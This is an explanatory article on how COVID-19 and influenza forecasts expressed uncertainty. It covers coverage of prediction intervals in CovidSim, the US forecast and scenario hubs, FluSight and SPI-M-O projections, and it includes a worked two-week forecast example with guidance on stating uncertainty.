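| COVID-19 Scenarios | Left out | Ranges for R0 and the effects of interventions |
| CovidSim in Report 9 | In the model, but no range in the main death tolls | Separate results for a few values of R0 |
| CovidSim, Edeling and colleagues | Tested separately | Ranges for 19 inputs, with R0 fixed in each scenario |

For national death tolls, the seed test supports Noll's view that the inputs deserved attention first. It doesn't settle his disagreement with John about smaller places, where the conditions that call for a stochastic model are much more common. COVID-19 Scenarios offered the same kind of band for a whole country and for a small region with few cases, but the band was much less complete for the small region.

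In Nature's *What COVID forecasters can learn from climate models* (2020), Ferguson defended how the Imperial team had presented Report 9. He said that probabilistic forecasts hadn't been possible in March, and that the team had presented uncertainty in the inputs since then. Coveney, who led the CovidSim study, told the University of Amsterdam (2020) that the team "did the best job possible under the circumstances". He recommended running such models as ensembles from then on, as climate scientists do.

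That defence is fair for March. Report 9 mainly concluded that the country would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous, and a wider band would hardly have weakened that conclusion. It would have cast much more doubt on the exact death tolls and on any comparison with a fixed number of intensive care beds. A single projection can fall just below capacity while a large share of plausible runs exceed it.

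### Deaths outside the band

CovidSim's distribution didn't match recorded deaths in the United Kingdom, even with 19 uncertain inputs. Recorded deaths were clearly higher than projected in the strict scenario, and the looser scenario came closer but still fitted poorly. The simulated epidemic took off too slowly in both, and Edeling and colleagues concluded that the real one must have started earlier than Report 9 assumed.

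This isn't a fair test of coverage because the simulated policies differed from the real ones. In the model, schools reopen and social distancing ends on the same day, which never happened in Britain. Report 9 also did not claim to forecast deaths over the following months. The mismatch still shows that a band can allow for 19 uncertain inputs and be in the wrong place if the start date or the policy is wrong.

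Edeling and colleagues tried to make the policy more realistic by estimating the thresholds from hospital data. They multiplied 1,987, the seven-day average of hospital admissions on 25 March, by the 12% of patients who went to intensive care, and used the result, 238, as the weekly threshold for starting restrictions. A seven-day average is normally a number per day, though, which would make the weekly figure about 1,670. The projections with the lower threshold looked much like the earlier ones, but if 238 was a daily figure, the test is little evidence of how the model would have behaved with realistic thresholds.

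Some of the missing deaths may have come from transmission in hospitals and care homes, which accounted for a significant part of the spread in Britain. CovidSim didn't model this transmission explicitly, and trying wider ranges for the existing inputs or more random seeds would not have added it.

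## The US forecast and scenario hubs: checking intervals against outcomes

CovidSim's intervals were never fairly tested against recorded deaths, because the policies it simulated never happened. A forecast for the next few weeks is easier to test if someone records it before the outcome is known. In April 2020, CDC and a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub to collect such forecasts. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

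The hub followed the same routine every week:

1. Each team submitted forecasts of weekly deaths or cases, usually for one to four weeks ahead, for the whole country and for individual states. Case forecasts also covered counties.
2. Each forecast was a set of quantiles. A death forecast had 23, from the 1st to the 99th percentile, and a case forecast had seven. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles mark the ends of a 95% prediction interval.
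3. The hub combined the submissions into an ensemble forecast. From late July 2020 it took the median of the models' values for each quantile. If five models put the 97.5th percentile at 90, 110, 120, 150 and 400 deaths, the ensemble's value was 120, so one wild forecast had little effect.
4. Once the counts arrived, evaluators compared them with the stored forecasts.

The hub also ran a simple baseline model. Its median forecast for every future week was the latest weekly count, and its interval was based on the size of past week-to-week changes. Many teams did no better than this model, even though it included no epidemiology.

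### Scoring an interval

The interval score penalises both misses and width. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, it is

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval, if y is outside)

Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each case of distance between the count and the interval adds as much to the score as 40 cases of width.

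The earlier forecast of 100 cases had a Poisson interval of 80 to 120 and a negative binomial interval of 45 to 175. If the count is 130, the Poisson interval scores 40 + 40 × 10 = 440 and the negative binomial interval scores 130. If the count is 105, the Poisson interval scores 40 and the negative binomial interval still scores 130. The next table gives approximate average scores over many counts.

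| Interval | Average score if counts are Poisson | Average score if counts are negative binomial, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 120 | 47 | 480 |
| 45 to 175 | 130 | 160 |

Each interval scores best when it matches the real variation. Statisticians call such a score proper, because forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe.

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the median m with K intervals of different levels:

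WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum of (α/2 × interval score)] / (K + ½)

With a median of 100, a single interval from 80 to 120 and a count of 130, the score is (15 + 0.025 × 440)/1.5 = 17.3. The interval from 45 to 175 would score 12.2. If the count were 105, the narrow interval would score better, at 2.3 compared with 3.8 for the wide one.

The weight α/2 cancels the 2/α in the penalty, so each case by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds the same amount to the score at every level. Width adds much less to the score for a 95% interval than for a 50% one. If a team gives the same number for all its quantiles, the WIS equals the absolute error.

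Because the score is measured in cases or deaths, large states and large waves dominate an average. Evaluators therefore also report a relative WIS, which compares a model's error with the baseline's and adjusts for the weeks and places the model covered. A value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

A model can have a good relative WIS and still have poor coverage. In the hub's evaluation of death forecasts, one model had a relative WIS of 0.75, but its 95% intervals contained only 52% of the later counts. Another had a worse relative WIS, 1.25, but 86% coverage. The first model's central estimates were accurate enough to offset its overconfidence in the score, but a hospital using its upper limit as a reasonable worst case would have been badly misled.

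### Death forecasts: 90% coverage from the ensemble

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. Across the 50 states, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of the later death counts, and its 50% intervals contained 53%. Its relative weighted interval score of 0.61 was the best of any model.

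Most individual models' intervals were too narrow. Across all 28 models, the median coverage of the 95% intervals was 79%, and the lowest was 31%. Apart from the ensemble, only two models reached 90%. The baseline's coverage was 88%, nearly as high as the ensemble's, but its errors were much larger.

For most models, coverage changed little between one and four weeks ahead. Errors were about 76% larger at four weeks than at one, so the intervals must have widened roughly in proportion. For the few teams that forecast up to 20 weeks ahead, coverage stayed level or fell at longer horizons. The largest increase in error came from outcomes above the forecasts, because these teams had not allowed enough for a new rise in deaths.

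Performance also varied between waves. Cramer and colleagues looked at several states with severe or early waves. In North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the counts. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but the intervals were very wide. Forecasts tended to be too low when deaths were rising and too high when deaths were falling.

Average coverage of 90% can hide long periods when the intervals fail. For example, coverage could be 97% in 85% of weeks and 50% in the rest. Forecasts for 50 states in one week are also far from 50 independent tests, since a national wave can push outcomes in many states outside their intervals at once.

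Judging forecasts only by the surges would be misleading, though. Even a perfectly calibrated 95% interval misses one week in twenty on average, and an evaluator who picks out the weeks with surprising increases will find many of those misses. Cramer and colleagues warn that such a test favours models that regularly predict extreme changes, including when none occur.

### Case forecasts: less than 50% coverage during surges

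Selection of that kind can't explain how the case forecasts performed. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021. Coverage of the 95% intervals dropped below 50% while cases were rising in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, coverage of the ensemble's state forecasts was below 50% even one week ahead. These surges lasted for weeks, so after the first misses the teams had seen cases rising and could have widened their intervals.

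If forecast errors are normal and centred on zero, an interval that covers 50% of outcomes is about a third as wide as one that covers 95%. The errors here were not centred, because teams generally predicted too few cases during growth and too many during decline. Widening the intervals symmetrically would have put half the extra width on the wrong side of the forecast.

The case forecasts also had worse coverage at four weeks than at one, unlike most of the death forecasts. At the state level, only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline. In the growing and declining phases, the baseline's flat forecast beat most teams only because its interval was wider. Teams most often forecast an increase for weeks when cases turned out to be peaking.

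One submission, LNQ-ens1, had coverage of at least 90% at every geographical scale. It combined three machine learning models with weights chosen by hand each week. Its forecasts stopped in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so its coverage isn't directly comparable with that of models that forecast those waves.

CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021 because they had failed repeatedly. In the last set it posted, most locations' counts fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval at every horizon from one to four weeks.

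Deaths were probably easier to forecast because reported cases are an early signal of deaths several weeks ahead, and nearly all the death models used case data. Traditional surveillance provided no similar early signal for cases. When Lopez and colleagues excluded weeks with revised or outlying counts, their results hardly changed, so data errors explain little of the difference in performance between phases.

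### Influenza forecasts after the pandemic

CDC has run a similar exercise for influenza, called FluSight, since 2013. Teams now forecast weekly hospital admissions for the current week and the next three. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) evaluates three seasons. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for a baseline and for FluSight's regular ensemble, which is a simple median like the COVID-19 hub's.

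| Season | Ensemble, national | Ensemble, states and territories | Baseline, national | Baseline, states and territories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 81% | 81% | 64% | 68% |
| 2023–24 | 91% | 92% | 85% | 86% |
| 2024–25 | 92% | 91% | 71% | 78% |

The 2024–25 season had several peaks and rapid changes, which probably explains the baseline's poor coverage. The ensemble did well by comparison, with about seven misses in 84 national forecasts. But those forecasts came from only 21 weekly submissions with overlapping target weeks, so one bad month could account for all seven misses.

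The ensemble's 50% intervals contained 70% of the national counts that season, while its 95% intervals contained slightly fewer than 95%. The 50% intervals were therefore too wide for ordinary weeks, and the 95% intervals were slightly too narrow to cover extreme weeks often enough. Widening or narrowing all the intervals by the same factor would fix one of these problems and worsen the other.

Frutos and colleagues also tested ensembles that gave more weight to recently accurate models. The best version for national forecasts in 2024–25 averaged the models using weights based on the previous two weeks. It had 20% less error than the regular ensemble and 96% coverage, but in 2022–23 its error was more than twice the regular ensemble's. Frutos and colleagues think the simple median may still be the better choice until one weighting method does well consistently.

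COVID-19 intervals also tended to be too narrow. In the *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, most models' 50% intervals contained between 40% and 60% of outcomes, but more models fell below 50% than above it.

Rapid changes were still hard to forecast in the 2025–26 season. In February, CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* cautioned that the influenza ensemble, which then combined 37 forecasts from 29 groups, might not reliably predict them. Accuracy had already declined during such periods that season. CDC's earlier *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* found that coverage was lowest at that season's peak in hospital admissions.

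### Forecasts and scenario projections

The hubs discussed so far collected forecasts, which predict what will happen. A scenario projection predicts what would happen under certain assumptions, such as 80% of adults being vaccinated and no new variant appearing. Its 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time when those assumptions hold. If they turn out false, an outcome outside the interval is not evidence against it.

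To turn scenarios into a forecast, a modeller would need a probability for each one, and the scenarios would have to cover every possible future:

P(outcome in range) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(outcome in range, given the scenario)

Most sets of scenarios meet neither condition, so the range between the best and worst scenarios isn't a 95% interval for what will happen.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, founded in December 2020, asked several teams to model the same scenarios three to twelve months ahead. Every round after the first had four scenarios, combining two values for each of two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant. The organisers usually chose values on either side of what they expected.

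The method for combining long projections matters because the models may disagree completely. Suppose one model gives a 95% interval of 80 to 120 cases and another gives 180 to 220. Averaging the limits produces 130 to 170, a range to which both models assign almost no probability. Averaging the probabilities produces about 84 to 216, which is wide enough to reflect the disagreement. The Scenario Modeling Hub eventually chose to average the probabilities, leaving out the highest and lowest at each value.

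### How often reality matched the scenarios

In *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* (2023), Howerton, Contamin and colleagues evaluated the 14 rounds that the hub released between February 2021 and November 2022. They could check 19 of the 28 uncertain factors against later data. For 14 of those 19, the true value lay between the two assumed values for most of the projection period. They had no good data on how well people followed social distancing rules, so they could not check those assumptions.

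New variants were the biggest problem for the projections. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that no scenario had included became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Omicron made one further round obsolete before the round was released.

To test the intervals fairly, Howerton and colleagues dropped the weeks after such a takeover and kept only the scenarios closest to what happened. This left 292 weeks. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the outcome.

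| Quantity | Ensemble | Median individual model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

The ensemble's intervals missed the observed outcomes about four times as often as they should have, so the description of its coverage as near the target is generous. The individual models, most of them compartmental, had intervals that missed more than half the time, even with the most favourable choice of scenario.

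A scenario also leaves a lot unspecified. Two rounds in mid-2021 correctly bracketed Delta's transmissibility, but the projections still missed the timing and size of the wave. Vaccine protection faded unexpectedly quickly, the variant differed in other ways, and people changed their behaviour after a quiet early summer. Checking the listed assumptions would miss all of these factors. Conversely, the most plausible scenarios didn't score best in 43% of comparisons, so some projections probably scored well for reasons other than realistic assumptions.

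The ensemble still had 39% to 58% less error than a model that held the latest level constant. It had more error than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, but those used newer data for most of the period. It anticipated only 24% of increases.

Scenario projections can be useful even with poor coverage. The Delta rounds gave an important warning of a resurgence, and later rounds informed the US decision to recommend updated boosters to a wide age range. A vaccine decision depends on the difference between scenarios with and without the vaccine, and some errors affect both about equally. Coverage of weekly counts doesn't measure how accurate that difference is.

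CDC also uses scenarios in the outlook it publishes each August, before the respiratory virus season. It judged that the scenarios gave decision-makers useful ranges in 2024–25, though the summary of its *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* gives no stricter standard for "useful". The *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the overall peak fell within the expected range, but individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected. A total can fall within its range because errors in its parts offset each other, so the result offers little reassurance to a hospital planning for one disease.

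### Do these records favour one type of model?

Both mechanistic and mostly statistical models were near the top among the COVID-19 death forecasts, but compartmental models were also near the bottom. UMass-MechBayes, a Bayesian compartmental model, had 93% coverage, while two other compartmental models, IHME-SEIR and UCLA-SuEIR, had 59% and 31%. CMU-TimeSeries, a statistical model, had 77%. Whether a model is compartmental is therefore a poor guide to whether its intervals are reliable.

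The influenza record is longer. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026) compares model types over ten seasons. Up to 2019–20, when the target was influenza-like illness, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine learning ones. In later seasons, when the target was hospital admissions, the model types did not differ consistently. Teams that had taken part for more years also tended to be more accurate, so part of any gap between model types may reflect experience.

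Teams also differed in their data, fitting methods and manual adjustments, and many changed their models over time. Lopez and colleagues could not separate these effects, and the same problem prevents any clean comparison of deterministic and stochastic models. Even the same equations can give different intervals when fitted differently. Karami, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting*, fitted the same deterministic models using Bayesian methods and least squares. Bayesian fitting usually represented uncertainty better, while least squares often gave more accurate central forecasts.

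The size of the errors gives some indirect evidence that switching from deterministic to stochastic equations would have done almost nothing to prevent the large misses at state level. In a state with 20,000 infectious people and a reproduction number of 1.5, chance in transmission eventually adds an uncertainty of 1.6% by the earlier formula, or about 3% with superspreading as strong as in SARS. But if a team expects level cases and they grow by 5% a day, the forecast is too low by a factor of almost three after three weeks. The teams needed to allow for changes in the transmission rate.

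For counties, however, most models did worse against the baseline where populations were smaller. Lopez and colleagues suggest that chance is the likely reason and that local models may need to include it. This explanation fits the calculations for small outbreaks, but the results don't prove it. Unpredictable noise alone would push every model's relative WIS towards 1, yet some models had values above 1 in small counties, meaning they did worse than the baseline. The baseline's interval automatically reflects past local variation from both transmission and reporting, so a model that omits either kind of noise could do worse.

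### Two versions of one model

A better test gives both kinds of model the same equations and data. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. A physics-informed neural network is trained to satisfy a set of differential equations as well as match data. The one in this paper learned the solutions of an SEIR model with 16 age groups and deaths, so it acted as a fast deterministic version of that model. The paper compared it with a stochastic version that used random draws to move people between states.

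Both versions made forecasts one to four weeks ahead, first for two simulated epidemics and then for weekly COVID-19 deaths in London in early 2020. The table shows the coverage of their intervals.

| Data | Interval | Neural network | Stochastic model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, R0 = 1.5 | 50% | 34% | 81% | 33% |
| | 90% | 55% | 100% | 58% |
| Simulated, R0 = 2.0 | 50% | 21% | 96% | 41% |
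| | 90% | 32% | 100% | 59% |
| London deaths | 50% | 8% | 18% | 62% |
| | 90% | 39% | 44% | 79% |

Rama and colleagues generated the simulated data from a deterministic curve and added reporting noise of about 10%. Transmission in these data involved no chance, so the results support including chance in transmission less strongly than they appear to. The network's intervals covered only parameter uncertainty, so they were credible intervals for the curve, but they were used to predict noisy counts. A 90% interval needs to extend about 16% either side of the curve for the reporting noise alone. Adding a reporting step to the deterministic model might well have fixed much of the problem.

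The stochastic model's 90% intervals were too wide, and chance can't explain that either. They contained every count, and early in the epidemic their upper limits were four to six times the observed value. With 1,000 people infected at the start, the earlier formula gives only 5% to 7% uncertainty from chance. The extra width probably came from the fitting method, which kept simulations that resembled the data and left a much wider range of possible values for R0.

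In London, both versions did far worse than the baseline. Neither included the lockdown or other changes in behaviour, and around the peak their forecasts three and four weeks ahead were about four to seven times too high. The intervals were often wide but still missed the outcome. The stochastic model's 90% intervals contained the outcome in three more of the 66 forecasts than the deterministic model's did.

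Even that small advantage depended on the fitting choices. Rama and colleagues repeated the London test using only the latest five weeks of data, equally weighted, instead of the whole record with more weight on recent weeks. The deterministic network's 90% intervals then contained 62% of the counts instead of 39%. The stochastic model's results hardly changed, so the network now had the higher coverage.

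## A two-week forecast with its uncertainty stated in full

The London intervals missed mainly because both models left out the lockdown, and an interval's width doesn't show what the model omitted. A forecaster can do better by adding sources of uncertainty to the range one at a time and then listing those it includes. The 14-day example is small enough to work through by hand.

The outbreak had 100 cases in 14 days, and the expected daily count grew at r = 0.1 per day to about 13. If that growth continues, the expected rate h days after the last count is 13.3 × e^(0.1h) cases a day, which is 27 after one week and 54 after two.

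### Adding one source at a time

**Counting error.** The forecast needs two estimates, the overall level of the outbreak and its growth rate. On a log scale, their errors add up to

variance of ln(rate) = 1/N + d²/(N × V)

Here N is the 100 cases, V is the variance of the case times (14.85 days squared, as before), and d is the number of days from the average case time, day 8.6, to the forecast date. The first term is the error in the level. The second is the error in r, which counts for more the further ahead the forecast goes. Two weeks ahead, d is 19.4 and the variance is 0.010 + 0.254 = 0.264. The standard deviation is 0.514, so the 95% range is

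53.8 × e^(±1.96 × 0.514) = 20 to 147

Nearly all of the forecast range's width comes from uncertainty in the growth rate. The range is lopsided because growth compounds, so raising the growth rate adds far more cases than lowering it by the same amount removes.

**Process noise.** With an infectious period of five days, each infectious person causes 0.3 infections a day, so 13.3 new cases a day implies 44 infectious people. The formula for chance in a growing epidemic adds

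(R0 + 1)/(R0 − 1) × (1 − e^(−0.1 × 14))/44 = 0.086

to the variance, which becomes 0.350. The range is now 17 to 171. The assumed infectious period hardly matters: D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues allow four to six days, and those values put the upper end at 181 and 166. The calculation also assumes that every infection is reported. If only half were, 88 people would be infectious, and the range would be 18 to 159.

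Chance in transmission also affected the 14 counts used to estimate r, which the Poisson formula ignores. As a check, we can consider a modeller who recorded every infection and recovery. Their standard error for r would be √((β + γ)/333), where 333 is the total number of days people spent infectious. This gives 0.039 instead of 0.026, but the modeller would also know exactly how many people are infectious today. Their range would be 16 to 180, so the simple sum is close enough.

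**Extra noise in the counts.** Now suppose the daily counts suggest a variance four times the Poisson value. The counting-error variance is then 4 × 0.264 = 1.056, and the range is

53.8 × e^(±1.96 × 1.027) = 7 to 403

Replacing 1.96 with 2.18, as before, allows for uncertainty in the factor of 4 and gives 6 to 505.

| What the range for the expected daily rate includes | After one week | After two weeks |
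|---|---|---|
| Nothing (central estimate) | 27 | 54 |
| Poisson counting error | 14–52 | 20–147 |
| Poisson counting error and process noise | 12–60 | 17–171 |
| Counting error with four times the Poisson variance | 7–100 | 7–403 |
| The same, with the factor of 4 uncertain | 6–116 | 6–505 |

### Counting the same noise twice

The last two rows leave out the process-noise term. The fourfold variance came from the scatter of the counts around a smooth curve, and erratic reporting, chance in transmission or both could have caused that scatter. If reporting caused all of it, the forecaster should add the process-noise term, which gives a range of 5 to 552. If chance in transmission caused some of it, the fourfold variance already includes process noise, and adding the term can count it twice.

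The overlap is only partial, because the term covers chance infections after day 14 and the scatter reflects earlier ones. The choice makes little difference in this example. It matters more in a simulation that draws every future count with four times the Poisson variance and also lets the epidemic itself vary at random, because the extra variance in the counts may already account for that random variation.

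When modellers can't separate process noise, observation noise and bias, Zelner and colleagues recommend putting more effort into communicating the uncertainty accurately, and they offer no statistical fix. For this forecast, accurate communication means telling readers that the extra variance came from the daily counts and that its cause is unknown.

All these ranges are for the expected rate, which nobody can observe. The range for a single day's count is wider. Even if the rate two weeks ahead were certain to be 54, a variance four times the mean would spread 95% of counts between about 29 and 86. Combining this scatter with the last row of the table gives a range of roughly 3 to 510 for that day's count. The lower end changes most in relative terms, because a rate of six a day often produces a count of two or three.

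### The statement that goes with the numbers

Suppose the 14 days were 1 to 14 March. A health agency could publish the forecast like this:

The central estimate is 27 reported cases on 21 March, with a 95% prediction range of 3 to 120, and 54 on 28 March, with a range of 3 to 510. The outbreak is probably growing, but how fast is very uncertain. The forecast uses daily counts from 1 to 14 March, which total 100 cases. The ranges allow for uncertainty in the growth rate and for daily counts that vary as much as they have so far. They make no separate allowance for chance in transmission after 14 March, and they leave out later corrections to the data and the possibility that growth is not exponential. The forecast assumes that behaviour, control measures and testing stay as they were in early March. If any of these changes, the ranges no longer apply. The method has no track record in this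 outbreak, and in past US forecasts of COVID-19 cases, 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the later counts during major surges. The forecast stops at 28 March because later ranges would be too wide to guide planning.

Lopez and colleagues found this coverage figure for the growth phases of three US waves. Their disease setting and methods were different, so the figure is a warning rather than an estimate of this forecast's coverage. Undercoverage isn't limited to surges. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021) found that the US hub's ensemble fell short of 95% coverage at nearly every horizon for cases, deaths and hospital admissions.

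The same data and the same growth rate could also produce this:

> Cases will reach 54 a day by 28 March (95% confidence interval 20 to 147).

The arithmetic is correct, but a reader would almost certainly misunderstand the forecast. The interval is for the expected rate, but people will compare it with the count on 28 March. It is also based on Poisson counts, although the variance in the data appears to be four times as large. If that larger variance is right, about a third of later counts would fall outside the interval instead of one in twenty. The word "will" also makes the assumption that behaviour stays unchanged for two weeks read as a prediction.

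### Comparison with published guidance

The main reporting standard is EPIFORGE, a checklist of 19 items. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) developed it with a panel of 46 people and presented it in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*. Panel members scored the importance of draft items from 1 to 10. Items averaging at least 8 stayed in, and those averaging 5 to 7 went to a final meeting for discussion.

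The Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling, Operational sub-group (SPI-M-O) regularly projected hospital admissions and deaths for the British government. The table uses its *Medium-Term Projections* of 26 May 2021 as a real example for comparison.

| Part of the statement | EPIFORGE | SPI-M-O, 26 May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and dates | A specific, observable target | Daily admissions and deaths over about four weeks |
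| Data | Source and processing of the data | Definitions, sources and a cut-off of 24 May |
| What the range includes and omits | Uncertainty explained, weaknesses described | 50% and 90% bands, with recent changes in policy and behaviour listed as omitted |
| Unchanged behaviour | Assumptions about current and future interventions | Stated beside the charts |
| Past coverage | Validation and the method of measuring accuracy | None |
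| Horizon | Stated and justified | No projection where numbers were very low |

EPIFORGE also asks for a plain-language summary that explains the uncertainty, and encourages a time-stamped version number for published results. The time stamp lets anyone confirm that a forecast came before the outcome.

The checklist standardises reporting and deliberately leaves the choice of method to the modeller. A paper could therefore satisfy the item on uncertainty by publishing the range of 20 to 147 and explaining that it assumes Poisson counts. A credible interval would also satisfy the item, even where readers need a prediction interval. Zelner and colleagues are stricter about content. They want modellers to include parameter uncertainty in the main result instead of leaving it to a sensitivity analysis, and they suggest registering a model's assumptions before the analysis.

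### "Not forecasts or predictions"

SPI-M-O warned at the start of its projections that they were "not forecasts or predictions". They showed what would happen if recent trends continued. England had relaxed restrictions on 17 May, a week before the data cut-off, and people infected as a result had barely begun to arrive in hospital. SPI-M-O therefore told readers to treat the May curves as showing what might have happened without the relaxation.

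The group sometimes gave no number. It paused projections where counts had become very low, and for admissions in Northern Ireland it gave only a consensus view that they would stay very low for four weeks. This agrees with the calculations for small outbreaks, where chance can easily outweigh the trend. By 12 October, SPI-M-O's *Medium-Term Projections* (2021) had too few models to combine for deaths in Wales and Northern Ireland, so the group said only that deaths would remain broadly flat. SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections, 8 December 2021* (2021) included a warning that the curves could not yet reflect the rapid rise of Omicron.

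The October charts for hospital admissions in England showed only the interquartile range, the middle half of the combined projections. Even if the model was perfect and every assumption held, half of the outcomes would fall outside this range. The charts for Wales and Northern Ireland also had a 90% band, so a reader comparing nations could easily mistake England's narrower band for greater certainty. The document labelled the 90% band a confidence interval in one place and a credible interval in another.

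The opening warning may not have worked well. *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an official British report on the pandemic, updated in January 2023, stresses that modelling is not forecasting, but acknowledges that this distinction was hard to get across to decision-makers, the press and the public. Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling group, was still explaining in the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about SPI-M-O* that the projections simply continued the recent trend. A dated curve with a shaded band looks like a forecast even when it is labelled otherwise. Naming the particular events that would make the curve wrong, as the May and December warnings did, probably helps more.

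Manley, Bayley and colleagues (2023) did score the projections as forecasts in *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*. They chose November 2021 to December 2022, when England had almost no legal restrictions, so continuing the trend was close to a real prediction. The combined projection, which gave each model equal weight, had better coverage overall than any single model. The models with the narrowest intervals for hospital admissions had the worst coverage. All of them tended to predict too many admissions, especially around peaks. Readers would have learned more from a line or two of this kind under each chart than from the general disclaimer.

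At the press conference of 31 October 2020, just before England's second lockdown, one chart put deaths as high as 1,500 a day by early December. The government later found an error and cut that upper figure to just under 1,000, according to City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown*. The government had published the data sources for the slides three days after the slides. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* also criticised the Prime Minister's use of a worst-case scenario whose data and assumptions had not been shared openly. The regulator asked governments to release a model's outputs, methods and key assumptions together.

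A background document, SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections explainer, 31 October 2020* (2020), listed what the projections left out, including future policy, behaviour and seasonal effects. The government published it on 27 November, three weeks into the lockdown.

### Is a range from 3 to 510 any use?

An official who has to decide how many beds to open can't do much with a range from 3 to 510. *Chapter 5* describes how policymakers craved certainty early in the pandemic and often took comfort from a single line on a graph. Officials may ignore a forecaster who publishes the full range and listen to one who publishes only 54.

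Zelner and colleagues cite research that found people recognised uncertainty when it was shown as an interval, and that being open about it did not undermine trust in the numbers. Describing the uncertainty only in words was less effective. But an official who trusts a range may still not know how many beds to open.

The simplest remedy is to forecast fewer days ahead. Suppose an agency publishes a range for the expected rate only if the upper end is at most ten times the lower end. With Poisson counting error alone, it could forecast 16 days ahead. Including process noise cuts this to 13 days. With fourfold variance and an uncertain factor, the limit is four days. A two-week forecast is therefore reasonable for this outbreak only if the counts are much less noisy than they look.

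A shorter forecast would still be uncertain, because even the rate on the last day of data has a range of 6 to 28 cases a day. With another two weeks of daily counts at the same growth rate and noise level, a two-week forecast of the expected rate would be good to within a factor of 1.9 in either direction instead of 9.4. But by then the outbreak would have grown to about 54 cases a day, and the growth rate might well have changed.

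Many forecasters project a few weeks ahead at most. David Dowdy, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, says in Physics World's *Public should be informed of uncertainties in model predictions of COVID-19 spread* that no COVID-19 model should project further than that. CDC's *Behind the Model* describes two-week hospital forecasts with 95% prediction intervals. The British group normally projected four or six weeks ahead but cut this to two when Omicron arrived. Manley and colleagues still found that the combined projection's errors were largest in that period, so even a short forecast can have large errors when the epidemic changes suddenly.

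An official may only need to know whether cases will exceed what local services can handle. Suppose that limit is an expected rate of 100 cases a day. If we treat the forecast range as a probability distribution, the chance of exceeding the limit after two weeks is 11% with Poisson counting error alone, 15% with process noise added, and 28% with fourfold variance and an uncertain factor. After one week, the chance is about 4% even with the extra variance.

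The official can use these probabilities to decide whether to prepare. If preparing has a fixed cost and prevents the loss that would come from being unprepared, it is worthwhile when the probability of that loss exceeds the cost divided by the loss. At 28%, the loss must be at least 3.6 times the cost, and at 11%, about nine times. The widest range in the table therefore gives the strongest case for acting, and the official could have decided to wait if the forecast had left out uncertainty.

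A forecast can also give the probability that the outbreak is growing. With fourfold variance, that probability is about 96%, even though the projected rate could be anywhere from 6 to 505.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) made such a forecast for Spain in *Predictability*. They fitted a deterministic model to data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the first lockdown. Their 95% band ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. They therefore gave a 26% chance that the existing measures would produce a peak, and a distribution of dates for the peak if it came. Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, and active cases peaked around 18 April.

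The peak doesn't show that 26% was wrong, because the forecast was for the earlier measures and an event with that probability happens about one time in four anyway. But there is reason to think the forecast was too confident, because Castro and colleagues treated the errors in the daily counts of active cases as independent, even though successive counts shared most of their cases, as the Ebola running totals did.

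They then fitted the model to noise-free artificial data, and the possible trajectories still spread out quickly. The data were generated with parameters that made the epidemic keep growing, yet the fit left a 3% chance that it was under control. Better reporting would narrow a forecast like this one, but it can't remove the effect of small errors in the growth rate.

The effect of a measure is often easier to estimate than the number of cases. Suppose a measure halves transmission from day 14. In the SIR model, expected daily cases two weeks later equal the original projection multiplied by ½ × e^(−7β), where β is the transmission rate before the measure. The central estimate falls from 54 cases a day to about 3. If the infectious period is five days, the 95% interval for r, −0.01 to 0.21, corresponds to β between 0.19 and 0.41. Across that range, the measure prevents 87% to 97% of the daily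 cases otherwise expected at that point.

An official deciding whether to introduce the measure may need that percentage more than the forecast. The percentage depends on the measure halving transmission, which is usually the hardest part to predict.

Before each step of England's exit from lockdown in 2021, SPI-M-O modellers dealt with this by choosing several values of R that might follow and projecting the epidemic under each, rather than guessing the size of the effect. Officials could see which increases in transmission would be manageable, and as new data arrived they could tell roughly which path the epidemic was on. *Chapter 5* describes "what if" questions as the most useful application of epidemic models, though also the most demanding.

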